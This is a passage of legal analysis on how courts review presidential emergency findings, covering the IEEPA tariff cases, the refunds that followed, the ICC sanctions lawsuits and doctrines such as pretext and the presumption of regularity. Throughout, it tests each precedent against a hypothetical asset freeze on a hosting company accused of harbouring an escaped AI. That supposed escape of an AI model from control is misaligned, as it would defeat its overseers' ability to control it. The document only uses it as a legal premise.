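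The evidence also differed. New York's lawyers had an administrative record, internal emails and sworn testimony about how Ross's explanation came about, while Hawaii's lawyers had mostly public statements. Those statements were strong evidence that Trump wanted to exclude Muslims, but they did not refute the review's findings about passports and criminal records. Roberts could treat those findings as a separate reason for the policy, whereas Ross had given no second reason.

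Subject matter probably influenced the justices too, since the census raised no question of national security. But an owner can partly control the choice of defendant. The hosting company would do better to accuse the Treasury, rather than the president, of pretext, much as the AI company Anthropic sued over its Pentagon designations in 2026. It would also need access to officials' messages, which judges do not readily grant.

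### The presumption of regularity

One obstacle is the presumption of regularity, which *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz 2025) describes as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. Courts ordinarily accept an agency's account of its process, evidence and reasons. A challenger usually needs clear evidence to overcome the presumption, and a strong showing of bad faith to question officials or obtain documents outside the agency's record.

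A leading precedent is *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), which concerned German patents that the government had seized under the Trading with the Enemy Act and sold. The justices presumed that the president's stated reasons were valid and that the facts behind them were true, a presumption that strongly favors a government defending a freeze.

The Court has since become less trusting, at least in one setting. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and Trump cited allegations that she had lied on mortgage documents. The government argued that courts could not review his decision, but the Supreme Court disagreed by 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts wrote that Congress had not left the meaning of "cause" to the president alone. He repeated his line about naiveté and warned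 that minor missteps could otherwise provide "a ready pretext" for removing a governor.

In Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*, Ryan Goodman and Jake Morganstein-Foley argue that *Cook* extends the reasoning of the census case to presidents. They also offer a narrower reading, in which the Court demanded a serious cause because of the central bank's special history and did not endorse inquiries into a president's motives. The narrower reading seems safer for now. The justices ruled for Cook only because Trump had given her no proper notice or chance to respond, and they did not decide whether the accusation was true or a pretext. Still, Roberts started from the premise that courts can review a president's determination unless Congress has provided otherwise, which would help an owner whose case depends on what a statutory condition means.

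Lower courts have gone further. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, October 30, 2026), published in the online law journal Just Security, sorts cases since January 20, 2025, into three categories: apparent disobedience of court orders, distrust of the government's information, and findings that an agency acted arbitrarily and capriciously. In the two months before the November 2025 edition, the disobedience category grew from 16 cases to 26, distrust from more than 35 to more than 60, and arbitrary and capricious action from 52 to 68. By March 2026 the distrust category had reached 90, according to Jordan Ascher in Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

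The study collects and quotes critical rulings, so readers can check what each judge wrote. The judges include appointees of presidents from both parties, including Trump. But the study does not count cases in which judges believed the government, so its totals do not show how often judges criticize the government. The categories also overlap, so adding the three totals would overstate the number of lawsuits. Litigation over Harvard's funding, for example, appears under both distrust and arbitrary action. Some entries record a finding that an official lied, while others record only a judge's suspicion. A decision can also be arbitrary without being dishonest. Xiaomi, for example, won on the ground of arbitrariness because the Pentagon's evidence was thin. A skeptical trial judge's ruling may not be final, since, as Ascher notes, the Supreme Court has consistently granted the administration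 interim relief.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticized Justice Department lawyers and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. The two projects are good evidence that many judges have stopped taking the government's word, but weaker evidence about freezes, because most of the listed disputes concern immigration, federal jobs and grants. In one of the few involving finance, a money-transfer company successfully challenged an order from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

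### Findings with a defined trigger

Judges have a firmer basis for review when a statute names an event that must happen before the president can act. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows him to detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Before 2025, presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. That March, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, and the government sent men it accused of belonging to the gang to a prison in El Salvador.

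On September 2, 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, blocked removals under the act by 2–1. The majority found "no invasion or predatory incursion". *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) explains that the panel based this finding on the government's own version of the facts. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented in more than 100 pages, arguing that courts should not second-guess the president.

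The ruling did not last, as the full court agreed four weeks later to rehear the case. It heard argument in January 2026 and dismissed the appeal in August. By then the government had removed the three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. According to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Dismisses Venezuelans’ Removal Appeal After Update* (2026), the judges also declined to let other detainees replace them. Law professor Steve Vladeck points out that the court therefore never decided the questions about presidential power. The government could similarly end a lawsuit it might lose over an AI freeze by unfreezing the plaintiffs' accounts and keeping everyone else's frozen.

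Using the panel's method, a judge can accept everything the government alleges about a gang and still hold that it is not an invasion. That method would not have helped the hosting company much anyway, because the government's allegations about an escaped AI, if accepted, meet the statutory condition. The company needs a court that will test whether the allegations are true.

In 2025, a court in Oregon rejected President Trump's stated grounds for deploying the National Guard, the part-time military force that state governors normally command. A federal statute lets the president take control of Guard troops if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump invoked it to send troops to Portland, where people were protesting outside an immigration building. Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, accepted that she owed him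 deference but compared his claims with the evidence of conditions in the city. In October she found his determination "simply untethered to the facts". After a trial, she permanently blocked the deployment. According to Just Security, she found key federal testimony inconsistent, speculative and unreliable.

Other courts have been more cautious. In June 2025 a federal appeals court let a similar deployment in Los Angeles continue during litigation, but rejected the argument that judges could not review the president's decision at all. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago while that case went on. It relied on the term "regular forces", which it thought probably meant the military, and so did not have to decide how dangerous the protests were.

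The Portland case is the closest of these to what the hosting company would want, because a trial judge heard witnesses and rejected a president's account of current events. But the protests took place on a public street, and local police had their own records of them. In an AI case, the government might be the only party claiming to have seen the escaped copy, and it could classify the evidence.

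## The tariff cases of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump declared the US trade deficit an emergency and used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. Importers argued that a deficit the country had run for decades could not be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". They won in the trade court, the appeals court and, in February 2026, the Supreme Court. None of these courts decided whether the threat was real, because each ruled against the tariffs on other grounds. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. That ruling would not help the hosting company, because IEEPA expressly authorizes freezes.

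### Two emergencies and a claim of no review

Trump found that illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China had created a public health crisis, and on February 1, 2025, he ordered tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. He also found that "large and persistent" trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and undermined supply chains, and on April 2 he ordered "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

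The President then kept changing the rates. The Supreme Court later recounted that he raised the reciprocal tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Together with the drug-trafficking tariff, this brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. He also changed which products the tariffs covered, eventually exempting beef, coffee, tea and some fertilizers.

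Hardly anyone disputed that smugglers bring drugs into the United States or that the country imports more than it exports. The importers disputed that these facts amounted to the emergencies Trump had declared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* records their argument that longstanding trade deficits were not the kind of threat IEEPA covers. A friend-of-the-court brief on the Brennan Center's website called the emergency finding an "obvious mistake", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1924 decision on rent control in Washington, D.C.

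Trump's order made this argument easier because it called the condition "persistent," and a persistent condition is hard to describe as unusual. The government could answer that an old problem becomes extraordinary once enough factories have closed. But the government also argued, more broadly, that courts could not review the declarations at all.

### The trade court's reading of "deal with"

Five small businesses, including the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, sued on April 14, 2025, in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs and trade disputes. Twelve states brought a similar case. Judges Gary Katzmann, Timothy Reif and Jane Restani decided both cases on May 28.

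In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected the government's argument that the dispute was a political question, because judges ordinarily interpret statutes even when the answer has political consequences. The court also examined section 1701, which lets the president use IEEPA's powers only to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat. The section does not grant those powers whenever the president "finds" or "determines" that such a threat exists.

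That helps anyone who challenges a finding under IEEPA, because Chief Justice Roberts relied on the words "whenever the President finds" when he deferred to the president in *Trump v. Hawaii*.

The judges used this opening cautiously, however. They took the threat from drug trafficking as Trump had described it, without asking whether it was unusual and extraordinary, and asked whether the tariffs dealt with it. In their view, that required a direct link between the measure and the problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. Collecting a tax on lawful imports does not stop a smuggler or help a foreign police force arrest one.

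Government lawyers said that the tariffs gave the president leverage, because foreign governments would act against traffickers to get the tariffs lifted. The judges replied that almost any burden might produce a concession on some unrelated subject. If leverage were enough, the president could use IEEPA for any purpose, despite its requirement that his actions deal with the threat.

This test is stricter than the one in *Yoshida*, the 1975 case about Nixon's import surcharge, which required only a reasonable relation between the measure and the emergency. It is also in tension with *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court approved the use of frozen assets as a "bargaining chip". The two decisions can be reconciled because the assets in 1981 belonged to Iran, whose conduct had caused the emergency, whereas American importers were paying the tariffs.

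The hosting company could use the trade court's test to challenge some freezes. If officials froze its payroll account to make it hand over its software, they would be seeking leverage. But a freeze on the account that supposedly pays for the AI's computers would pass easily, because it would cut off the money directly. A court applying the test would also accept the government's description of the threat, which is what the company mainly disputes.

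The trade court rejected the reciprocal tariffs on other grounds. It held that IEEPA could not give the president unlimited power over tariffs, and that Congress had already provided a narrower remedy for trade deficits in Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, with limits on rate and duration. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the deficits were an unusual and extraordinary threat.

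Current Federal Tax Developments' *Court of International Trade Strikes Down Presidential Tariffs Under IEEPA* reports that the court canceled the tariffs and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. On May 29 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, suspended the ruling, and in June it extended the suspension until the appeal was over, so the government kept collecting the tariffs from importers.

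### Two more rulings without a look at the facts

Also on May 29, a second court ruled against the tariffs. Learning Resources and a related company, which make educational toys, had sued in the ordinary federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The judge, Rudolph Contreras, had ruled for Xiaomi four years earlier.

The government wanted the case moved to the trade court, which has exclusive power over lawsuits that arise from laws providing for tariffs. Contreras refused, reasoning that IEEPA does not provide for tariffs. For the same reason, he concluded that the companies would probably win. He issued a preliminary injunction that protected only them, then suspended it while the government appealed. As with Xiaomi, he decided the case by interpreting a statute and did not need to judge either emergency.

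The Federal Circuit heard the trade court case en banc, with all its active judges instead of the usual panel of three. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), decided on August 29, it ruled 7–4 against the tariffs. The majority held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not cover these tariffs, which it called "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven judges in the majority would have gone further and held that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all. Judge Richard Taranto wrote for the four dissenters, who thought IEEPA did authorize the tariffs.

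The majority did not rule on the trade court's "deal with" test because its reasoning covered both the drug tariffs and the reciprocal tariffs. The test therefore remains one trial-level court's view, and other judges may follow or ignore it.

The Federal Circuit also told the trade court to reconsider how many importers its order should protect. In June 2025 the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts generally cannot issue injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. The appeals court left the tariffs in force while the government sought Supreme Court review.

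### The 6–3 decision

The Supreme Court combined the toy companies' case with the trade court case under the name *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* and agreed to speed up its review. It heard argument on November 5, 2025. On February 20, 2026, it held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

The government conceded that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. It relied on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax, including by tariff. He found no mention of tariffs or duties in IEEPA's list. The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it.

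Roberts also pointed out that IEEPA applies the verb "regulate" to both imports and exports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so part of the statute would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing. In the law's almost fifty years, no earlier president had found a tariff power in it.

The government cited *Yoshida*, which had upheld Nixon's surcharge. Roberts thought a single, expressly limited opinion from a specialized court was not enough to show what Congress meant in 1977.

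Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He disagreed with Roberts about the scope of the president's power, not about trade deficits or drugs. According to Roberts's opinion, Kavanaugh argued in part that IEEPA lets a president prohibit imports altogether, so it should also let him take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff, however mild, is a different kind of power because it raises money for the Treasury. Kavanaugh also thought Trump could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes.

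The toy companies were right about IEEPA, but the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the case they had won in Washington because they had sued in the wrong court. The Court held that only the trade court could hear challenges to the tariffs, because the tariffs changed the official tariff schedule. The hosting company would not face this problem, since a freeze on a bank account does not change any tariff.

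### What had a majority and what did not

The votes matter because the opinion's most critical remarks about emergencies are in a part that lacked a majority.

- **Six justices** joined Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B. These parts describe the tariffs, explain that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and hold that IEEPA's text does not authorize tariffs. The six were Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson.
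- **Three justices**, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, joined Parts II-A-2 and III. Part II-A-2 applies the major questions doctrine, and Part III is a short conclusion.

Under the major questions doctrine, judges will not read vague or general words in a statute as giving the executive a power of great economic and political importance; they require clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling about $430 billion in student loans. In the tariff case, Roberts readily called the question major because the government itself had predicted that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

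Government lawyers wanted an exception for emergency laws because those laws are meant to give presidents room to act. Roberts rejected the exception, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and that an emergency can "afford a ready pretext for usurpation" of Congress's powers. He wrote that, on the government's view, a president could gain unlimited tariff power through a declaration that no court could review, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him.

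A lawyer for the hosting company would certainly quote this passage. But Roberts used the claim of unreviewability to show how much power the government wanted, which gave him a reason to read IEEPA narrowly. He did not hold that the claim was wrong, and his argument partly depends on it, because a tariff power would be less alarming if judges could review the emergency behind it.

Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson declined to join the passage because they thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to decide the case without the major questions doctrine. They did not reject the passage itself, and Kagan's opinion suggests some of the same unease. It objected to a power to impose any tariff for any length of time on the president's "own say-so".

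Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion that nobody else joined. He wrote that if Trump won, a later president could declare a climate emergency, put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars and insist that no court could review the declaration. He also thought that Congress would struggle to override a president's veto to take the power back. His opinion undermines the reliance on Congress in older decisions such as *Yoshida*, but does not overrule them.

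Another passage in the majority's part of the opinion may be more useful to owners. The government had cited a 1976 case about oil imports, decided under a law that let the president take such action "as he deems necessary". Six justices replied that IEEPA contains no such sweeping language. They were discussing which measures a president may choose, not whether a threat exists. But in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court found nothing for judges to review because the statute used the word "deem". An owner could argue that the word's absence from IEEPA also leaves the finding of a threat open to review.

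### Why the freezing power survived

The Supreme Court tried not to disturb the rest of IEEPA. The majority wrote that each of the statute's nine verbs authorizes a distinct action against foreign actors, or against Americans who do business with them. Its examples of proper uses were a ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone's rebels and a 1995 order prohibiting dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Asset freezes are central to the statute's use. The Court also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, because the case required a decision only on tariffs.

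The arguments that defeated the tariffs are weak against a freeze. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it lets the president "block during the pendency of an investigation" and "prevent or prohibit" transactions in foreign-linked property. Presidents have used the law for freezes since November 1979, though they had never used it for tariffs. A freeze raises no revenue, so it does not use Congress's power to tax. An order against a dozen accounts is also far too small to count as a major question.

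The trade court later confirmed that the president can still use IEEPA on imports, even though the Supreme Court had ruled out tariffs under that law. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the court upheld Trump's use of IEEPA to end an exemption that let low-value packages enter the country duty-free.

The decision could still limit unusual orders in an AI crisis. If officials charged the hosting company a fee to release its accounts, or spent its frozen money on the search for the AI, they could not defend this as a milder form of freezing. The major questions doctrine might also apply if a president used IEEPA to shut down most of the country's rented computing. Gorsuch traced the doctrine partly to old English cases about the seizure of property. In 1786, a court ruled against a knife makers' guild that had seized a member's forks, because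 Parliament had not expressly given it that power. Another judge, in a case about a writer's papers, said such a power should be "as clear as it is extensive".

These cases would matter most for a new statute. If a legislature let officials take "any measures needed" against an escaped AI, an owner could argue that such general words do not include seizing money. If the law plainly authorized freezes, the owner could not make that argument and would again have to challenge the emergency finding.

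### The replacement tariffs

On the day he lost the case, Trump announced replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act. Congress had enacted that law in January 1975, while the government was appealing its first loss over Nixon's surcharge. Section 122 allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days, unless Congress extends it. The new tariff of 10% on most imports took effect on February 24, 2026, and was due to end on July 24.

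This power depends on a different condition, that "fundamental international payments problems" require import restrictions, including to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. A country's balance of payments covers its financial dealings with the rest of the world, including foreign investment, whereas its trade balance covers only exports and imports. When Congress wrote the section, the world had just abandoned a system of fixed exchange rates in which foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold, so a payments deficit could drain the country's reserves.

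In the IEEPA case, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that trade deficits were conceptually distinct from balance-of-payments deficits, to explain why Section 122 did not bar the reciprocal tariffs. That argument caused trouble for the government a few months later, when it was defending a Section 122 tariff that was lawful only if there was a balance-of-payments problem.

Twenty-four states and two businesses, the spice company Burlap & Barrel and the toy company Basic Fun, sued in March. In *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for the two businesses and Washington State on May 7 by summary judgment, without a trial. It dismissed the claims of the other 23 states because they were not importers. The ruling protected only the three successful plaintiffs, so everyone else still had to pay the tariffs.

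Section 122 gives challengers a good textual argument for review. Its rule on restricting imports applies "whenever fundamental international payments problems require" such measures. Two rules later, the rule on increasing imports begins "Whenever the President determines". Because only the rule on increasing imports mentions the president's determination, an importer can argue that the problems must actually exist before the president can restrict imports.

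On June 11 the Federal Circuit let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal and concluded that the government was likely to win, ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports. The appeal outlasted the tariff's 150 days. According to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*, the two businesses later asked the appeals judges to preserve the trade court's ruling, arguing that Trump had misapplied the law on payments deficits.

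The time limit helped most importers more than the lawsuit did. A limit would be similarly useful in an AI freeze power, because a freeze that ended after, say, 30 days would release the owner's money even if no judge had ruled. But a short limit also makes it easier for the government to act on a weak finding and finish before an appeals court can rule against it. Legislators could reduce that risk by forbidding a second freeze on the same facts.

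### Getting the money back

The Supreme Court's opinion did not explain how to repay the tariffs. Justice Barrett had worried at oral argument that refunds could be a mess. The government owed about $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*). In March 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled that all of these importers were entitled to refunds, whether or not they had sued, and then issued an order covering them all.

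The customs agency set up an electronic claims system and made the first payments around May 11. By July 31 it had paid back about $100 billion, including interest, and had accepted about $129 billion in refunds for processing, according to a court filing cited in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). Total payments passed $115 billion in August.

The remaining claims have been harder. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that the agency postponed one stage so that the system would not disturb other duties. The next stage opened on October 6 and, according to *CBP Opens CAPE Phase 3 Refund Filing Channel* (2026), covered only importers that had sued and obtained a court order. Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reports that Customs cleared nearly 16 million imports in just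 over two weeks at this stage. Rogelberg reports that thousands of importers were still waiting in November, many of them small businesses or people who had bought goods online. Some had made errors in their claims, and others had imported through a larger company that was the official importer.

The government also disputes who must be repaid. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports the government's argument that Supreme Court precedent bars Eaton from ordering refunds for importers that did not sue. Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds* reports the importers' response that the trade court differs from other courts because its authority over trade law is nationwide. A class action may avoid the dispute because every class member counts as part of the lawsuit. Eaton's court certified a class in *Freestyle World, Inc.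 v. United States* in October, and the importers' lawyers have asked the court to order automatic refunds for the whole class.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | Trump orders the drug tariffs; the first takes effect on February 4 |
| April 2, 2025 | Trump declares the trade-deficit emergency and orders the reciprocal tariffs |
| April 14, 2025 | V.O.S. Selections and four other businesses sue |
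| May 28, 2025 | The trade court rules against both sets of tariffs |
| May 29, 2025 | The Federal Circuit suspends that ruling; Judge Contreras rules for the toy companies |
| August 29, 2025 | The Federal Circuit rules against the tariffs, which stay in force |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs; Trump announces the Section 122 tariff |
| March 2026 | Judge Eaton rules that all importers are entitled to refunds |
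| May 7, 2026 | The trade court rules against the Section 122 tariff |
| About May 11, 2026 | Refunds of the IEEPA tariffs begin |
| June 11, 2026 | The Federal Circuit lets the government keep collecting the Section 122 tariff |
| July 31, 2026 | Refunds reach about $100 billion |
| October 8, 2026 | The trade court certifies the refund class action |
| November 10, 2026 | The importers' lawyers request automatic refunds |
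| December 9, 2026 | Deadline for the government's response to that request |

The businesses got a final ruling ten months after they sued, and the first refunds came almost thirteen months after they sued. That was fast for a case of this size, and much faster than the charity cases of the 2000s. But the government collected the tariffs throughout, even though every court that examined its claim under IEEPA had rejected it. Appeals judges could justify the delay partly because the government could repay the money with interest.

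A frozen account would be simpler to undo in one respect, because the money is still in the bank and the government can release it with a single order. But the freeze could do much more harm in the meantime. An importer that pays a tariff can often raise its prices and stay in business, while a hosting company that cannot pay its staff or electricity bill would probably close long before ten months had passed.

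## US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, 2025 to 2026

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling left IEEPA's freezing power intact, so anyone who challenges a freeze needs a different argument. Americans who work with the International Criminal Court (ICC) have had some success arguing that the sanctions violate their First Amendment right to free speech. The ICC, in The Hague, tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member countries, not including the United States and Israel. In February 2025 President Trump declared its investigations of Americans and Israelis a national emergency and froze its chief prosecutor's assets. Judges have since barred the government from punishing several Americans for helping the ICC, but without examining whether the ICC's work is an emergency.

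### What the order forbids

Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14203*, found that the ICC lacked jurisdiction when it opened preliminary investigations of American and allied personnel and issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant. He determined that "any effort" by the court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute "protected persons" was an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security and foreign policy. Protected persons include Americans and the citizens of allied countries that have not joined the court. An investigation of a protected person counts as such a threat even if it never leads to an arrest.

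The order froze the property of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor. It also lets the secretary of state designate any foreign person who takes part in such an effort, materially assists it, or provides services to someone already under sanctions. The sanctions can therefore reach people who never worked on the Israeli or American cases. Designated people, their spouses and their children generally cannot enter the United States. The government gives no warning before freezing assets, because Trump found that people can move funds instantly and that notice would make a freeze "ineffectual". A president who froze accounts over an escaped AI would probably give the same reason.

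The Center for Constitutional Rights' *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al* reports that by August 2026 the administration had sanctioned eight ICC judges, the top prosecutors, United Nations expert Francesca Albanese and three Palestinian human rights organizations. On October 9, the administration announced sanctions on the court itself. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC* reports that these could punish companies that provide services to the court.

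A designation affects more than property in the United States. The order binds every "United States person", a term that includes American companies and their foreign branches. An American bank must freeze the target's account even at a branch in Europe, and an American card network cannot process the target's payments without a license. Foreign banks may close the target's accounts too, because many rely on American banks for dollar payments. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Albanese's family said in their lawsuit that the sanctions were "effectively debanking her" and made daily life nearly impossible. IEEPA normally protects donations of food, clothing and medicine, but Trump used an exception in the statute to forbid such donations to sanctioned people.

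The government can designate only foreigners under this order, but it can punish Americans who provide "funds, goods, or services" to those designated or for their benefit. Besides the criminal penalties, an American faces a civil fine of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The order does not define "services", so a lawyer who advised the prosecutor's office on a case about Myanmar could not be sure whether that work was now a crime.

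### Lawyers and professors who stopped working with the court

Trump had issued a similar order in June 2020, during an ICC investigation of the war in Afghanistan. A public interest law center and four law professors sued, and in 2021 Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal trial court in New York temporarily barred the government from punishing them. The government did not appeal, and President Biden soon revoked the order. The 2025 order repeated, word for word, the ban on services that Failla had found probably unconstitutional.

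Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued in Maine on April 11, 2025. Smith's organization had given the prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Radhakrishnan had been helping Afghans send the office evidence of the Taliban's sexual violence. Both stopped this work when Trump signed the order.

Judge Nancy Torresen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine ruled for the plaintiffs on July 18 in her *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Other restrictions face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a looser fit with an important interest. Torresen found that the ban probably failed even intermediate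 scrutiny. The government wanted to protect Americans and allies from prosecution, but it did not explain how evidence about Myanmar or Afghanistan would put them at risk. She contrasted the ban with the freeze on the Holy Land Foundation, which an earlier judge had found narrow enough because it was meant to stop American money from reaching Hamas.

She also noticed a tension in the government's position. Its lawyers suggested that it would not punish protected speech at all, yet said an order forbidding such punishment would harm national security.

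Her injunction only bars the government from penalizing the two advocates for providing "speech-based services to the ICC". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the injunction left the sanctions on foreigners in place and did not stop the government from adding more. In September 2025, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Smith v. Trump* shows no ruling on that request as of late June 2026.

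Law professors Gabor Rona, a plaintiff in the 2020 case, and Lisa Davis sued in New York on April 15, 2025. Rona had written briefs and articles supporting the ICC prosecutor's positions. Davis had drafted the prosecutor's office's policy on gender persecution and trained its investigators. After the sanctions order, she withdrew a publication and canceled a podcast appearance. Their case went to Judge Jesse Furman, who had ruled against the census citizenship question in 2019. Because nobody disputed the facts, he skipped the preliminary stage and issued a permanent injunction on July 30.

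Furman (2025), in *Rona v. Trump*, applied strict scrutiny because the order restricted the professors' speech only if it benefited Khan. He relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court treated a ban on training terrorist groups in international law as a restriction on the content of speech. The Court upheld that ban, but only after considering findings by Congress and a sworn government statement that any help to such groups furthers terrorism. Furman accepted that judges should respect the government's factual conclusions about security, but he found no comparable record in *Rona*. The order even appeared to forbid help with ICC cases that the United States had supported, such as those in Ukraine and Sudan.

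The government answered that a broad ban gives it leverage over Khan. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about frozen Iranian assets in *Dames & Moore*, but Furman thought that accepting it here would let a president punish almost any speech to discourage someone else's conduct. The government also said that the professors could apply to OFAC for a license, though it would not say whether they were entitled to one. Furman replied that requiring people to get permission before speaking, without clear standards for granting it, made the constitutional problem worse.

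This kind of review helps a challenger because the government must justify the restriction with evidence. A freeze on the hosting company's money would not ordinarily trigger it, because the freeze restricts spending, not speech. But if the order also banned services to the company, an outside engineer who wanted to advise the company or report on its software could bring the same claim that Rona and Davis brought.

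### IEEPA's exemption for information

The challengers' second argument relied on section 1702(b)(3) of IEEPA, which forbids the president to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress gave examples, from phonograph records to news wire feeds. Evidence, legal briefs and training materials all contain information, so the challengers said Trump had exceeded his powers.

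No judge in these cases decided whether the president had violated the exemption. In 2021, Judge Failla thought the claim was premature because the earlier order told officials to follow applicable law, and she would not assume that they meant to violate the exemption. Judge Torresen had the same concern. In July 2025 the Treasury wrote the exemption into its regulations for the ICC sanctions, and Rona and Davis dropped the claim.

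The exemption may protect less than its wording suggests. Government lawyers argued in the New York case that it covers only materials "widely circulated in a standardized format" and not "bespoke" ones. On that reading, Davis could publish an article about gender persecution but might commit a crime by advising a prosecutor on how to charge it. The lawyers also accepted that the order might forbid a brief written at Khan's request and in coordination with him. Furman cited these concessions as evidence that the order restricted protected speech.

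The exemption could matter in an AI case if the government tried to stop a company from publishing test results or technical reports abroad, but it would not unfreeze the hosting company's bank accounts.

### Two organizations win broader protection

Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN) and the Taxpayers Alliance Against Genocide sued in July 2026. They wanted to seek prosecutions over the war in Gaza and to work with Albanese and the sanctioned Palestinian groups. Their speech concerned the investigations that Trump had called an emergency, whereas Smith and Radhakrishnan had worked on Myanmar and Afghanistan. This made it harder for DAWN and the Taxpayers Alliance to argue that the order restricted speech unrelated to the government's purpose.

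Furman nonetheless ruled for them on October 13, citing his decision in *Rona*. He barred the government from penalizing the two organizations but refused to declare the whole order unconstitutional. On November 23 he expanded the protection and made it permanent, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

Akram-Boshar describes the November ruling as protecting individuals and organizations that submit evidence to the ICC. DAWN's *Judge Blocks Trump From Punishing Americans Advocating for Justice at the ICC* (2026) describes it as protecting "Americans". DAWN has reason to describe its victory broadly, and under *Trump v. CASA* an injunction normally covers only the plaintiffs, so an American who is not a plaintiff would be unwise to rely on these descriptions alone.

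Four larger organizations are seeking a ruling against the sanctions as a whole. Human Rights Watch, the Open Society Institute, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the American Friends Service Committee sued in New York on August 11, 2026, and asked for a preliminary injunction on September 1, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights. They argue that they need to work with the whole human rights movement, including their sanctioned Palestinian partners.

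### Cali v. Trump

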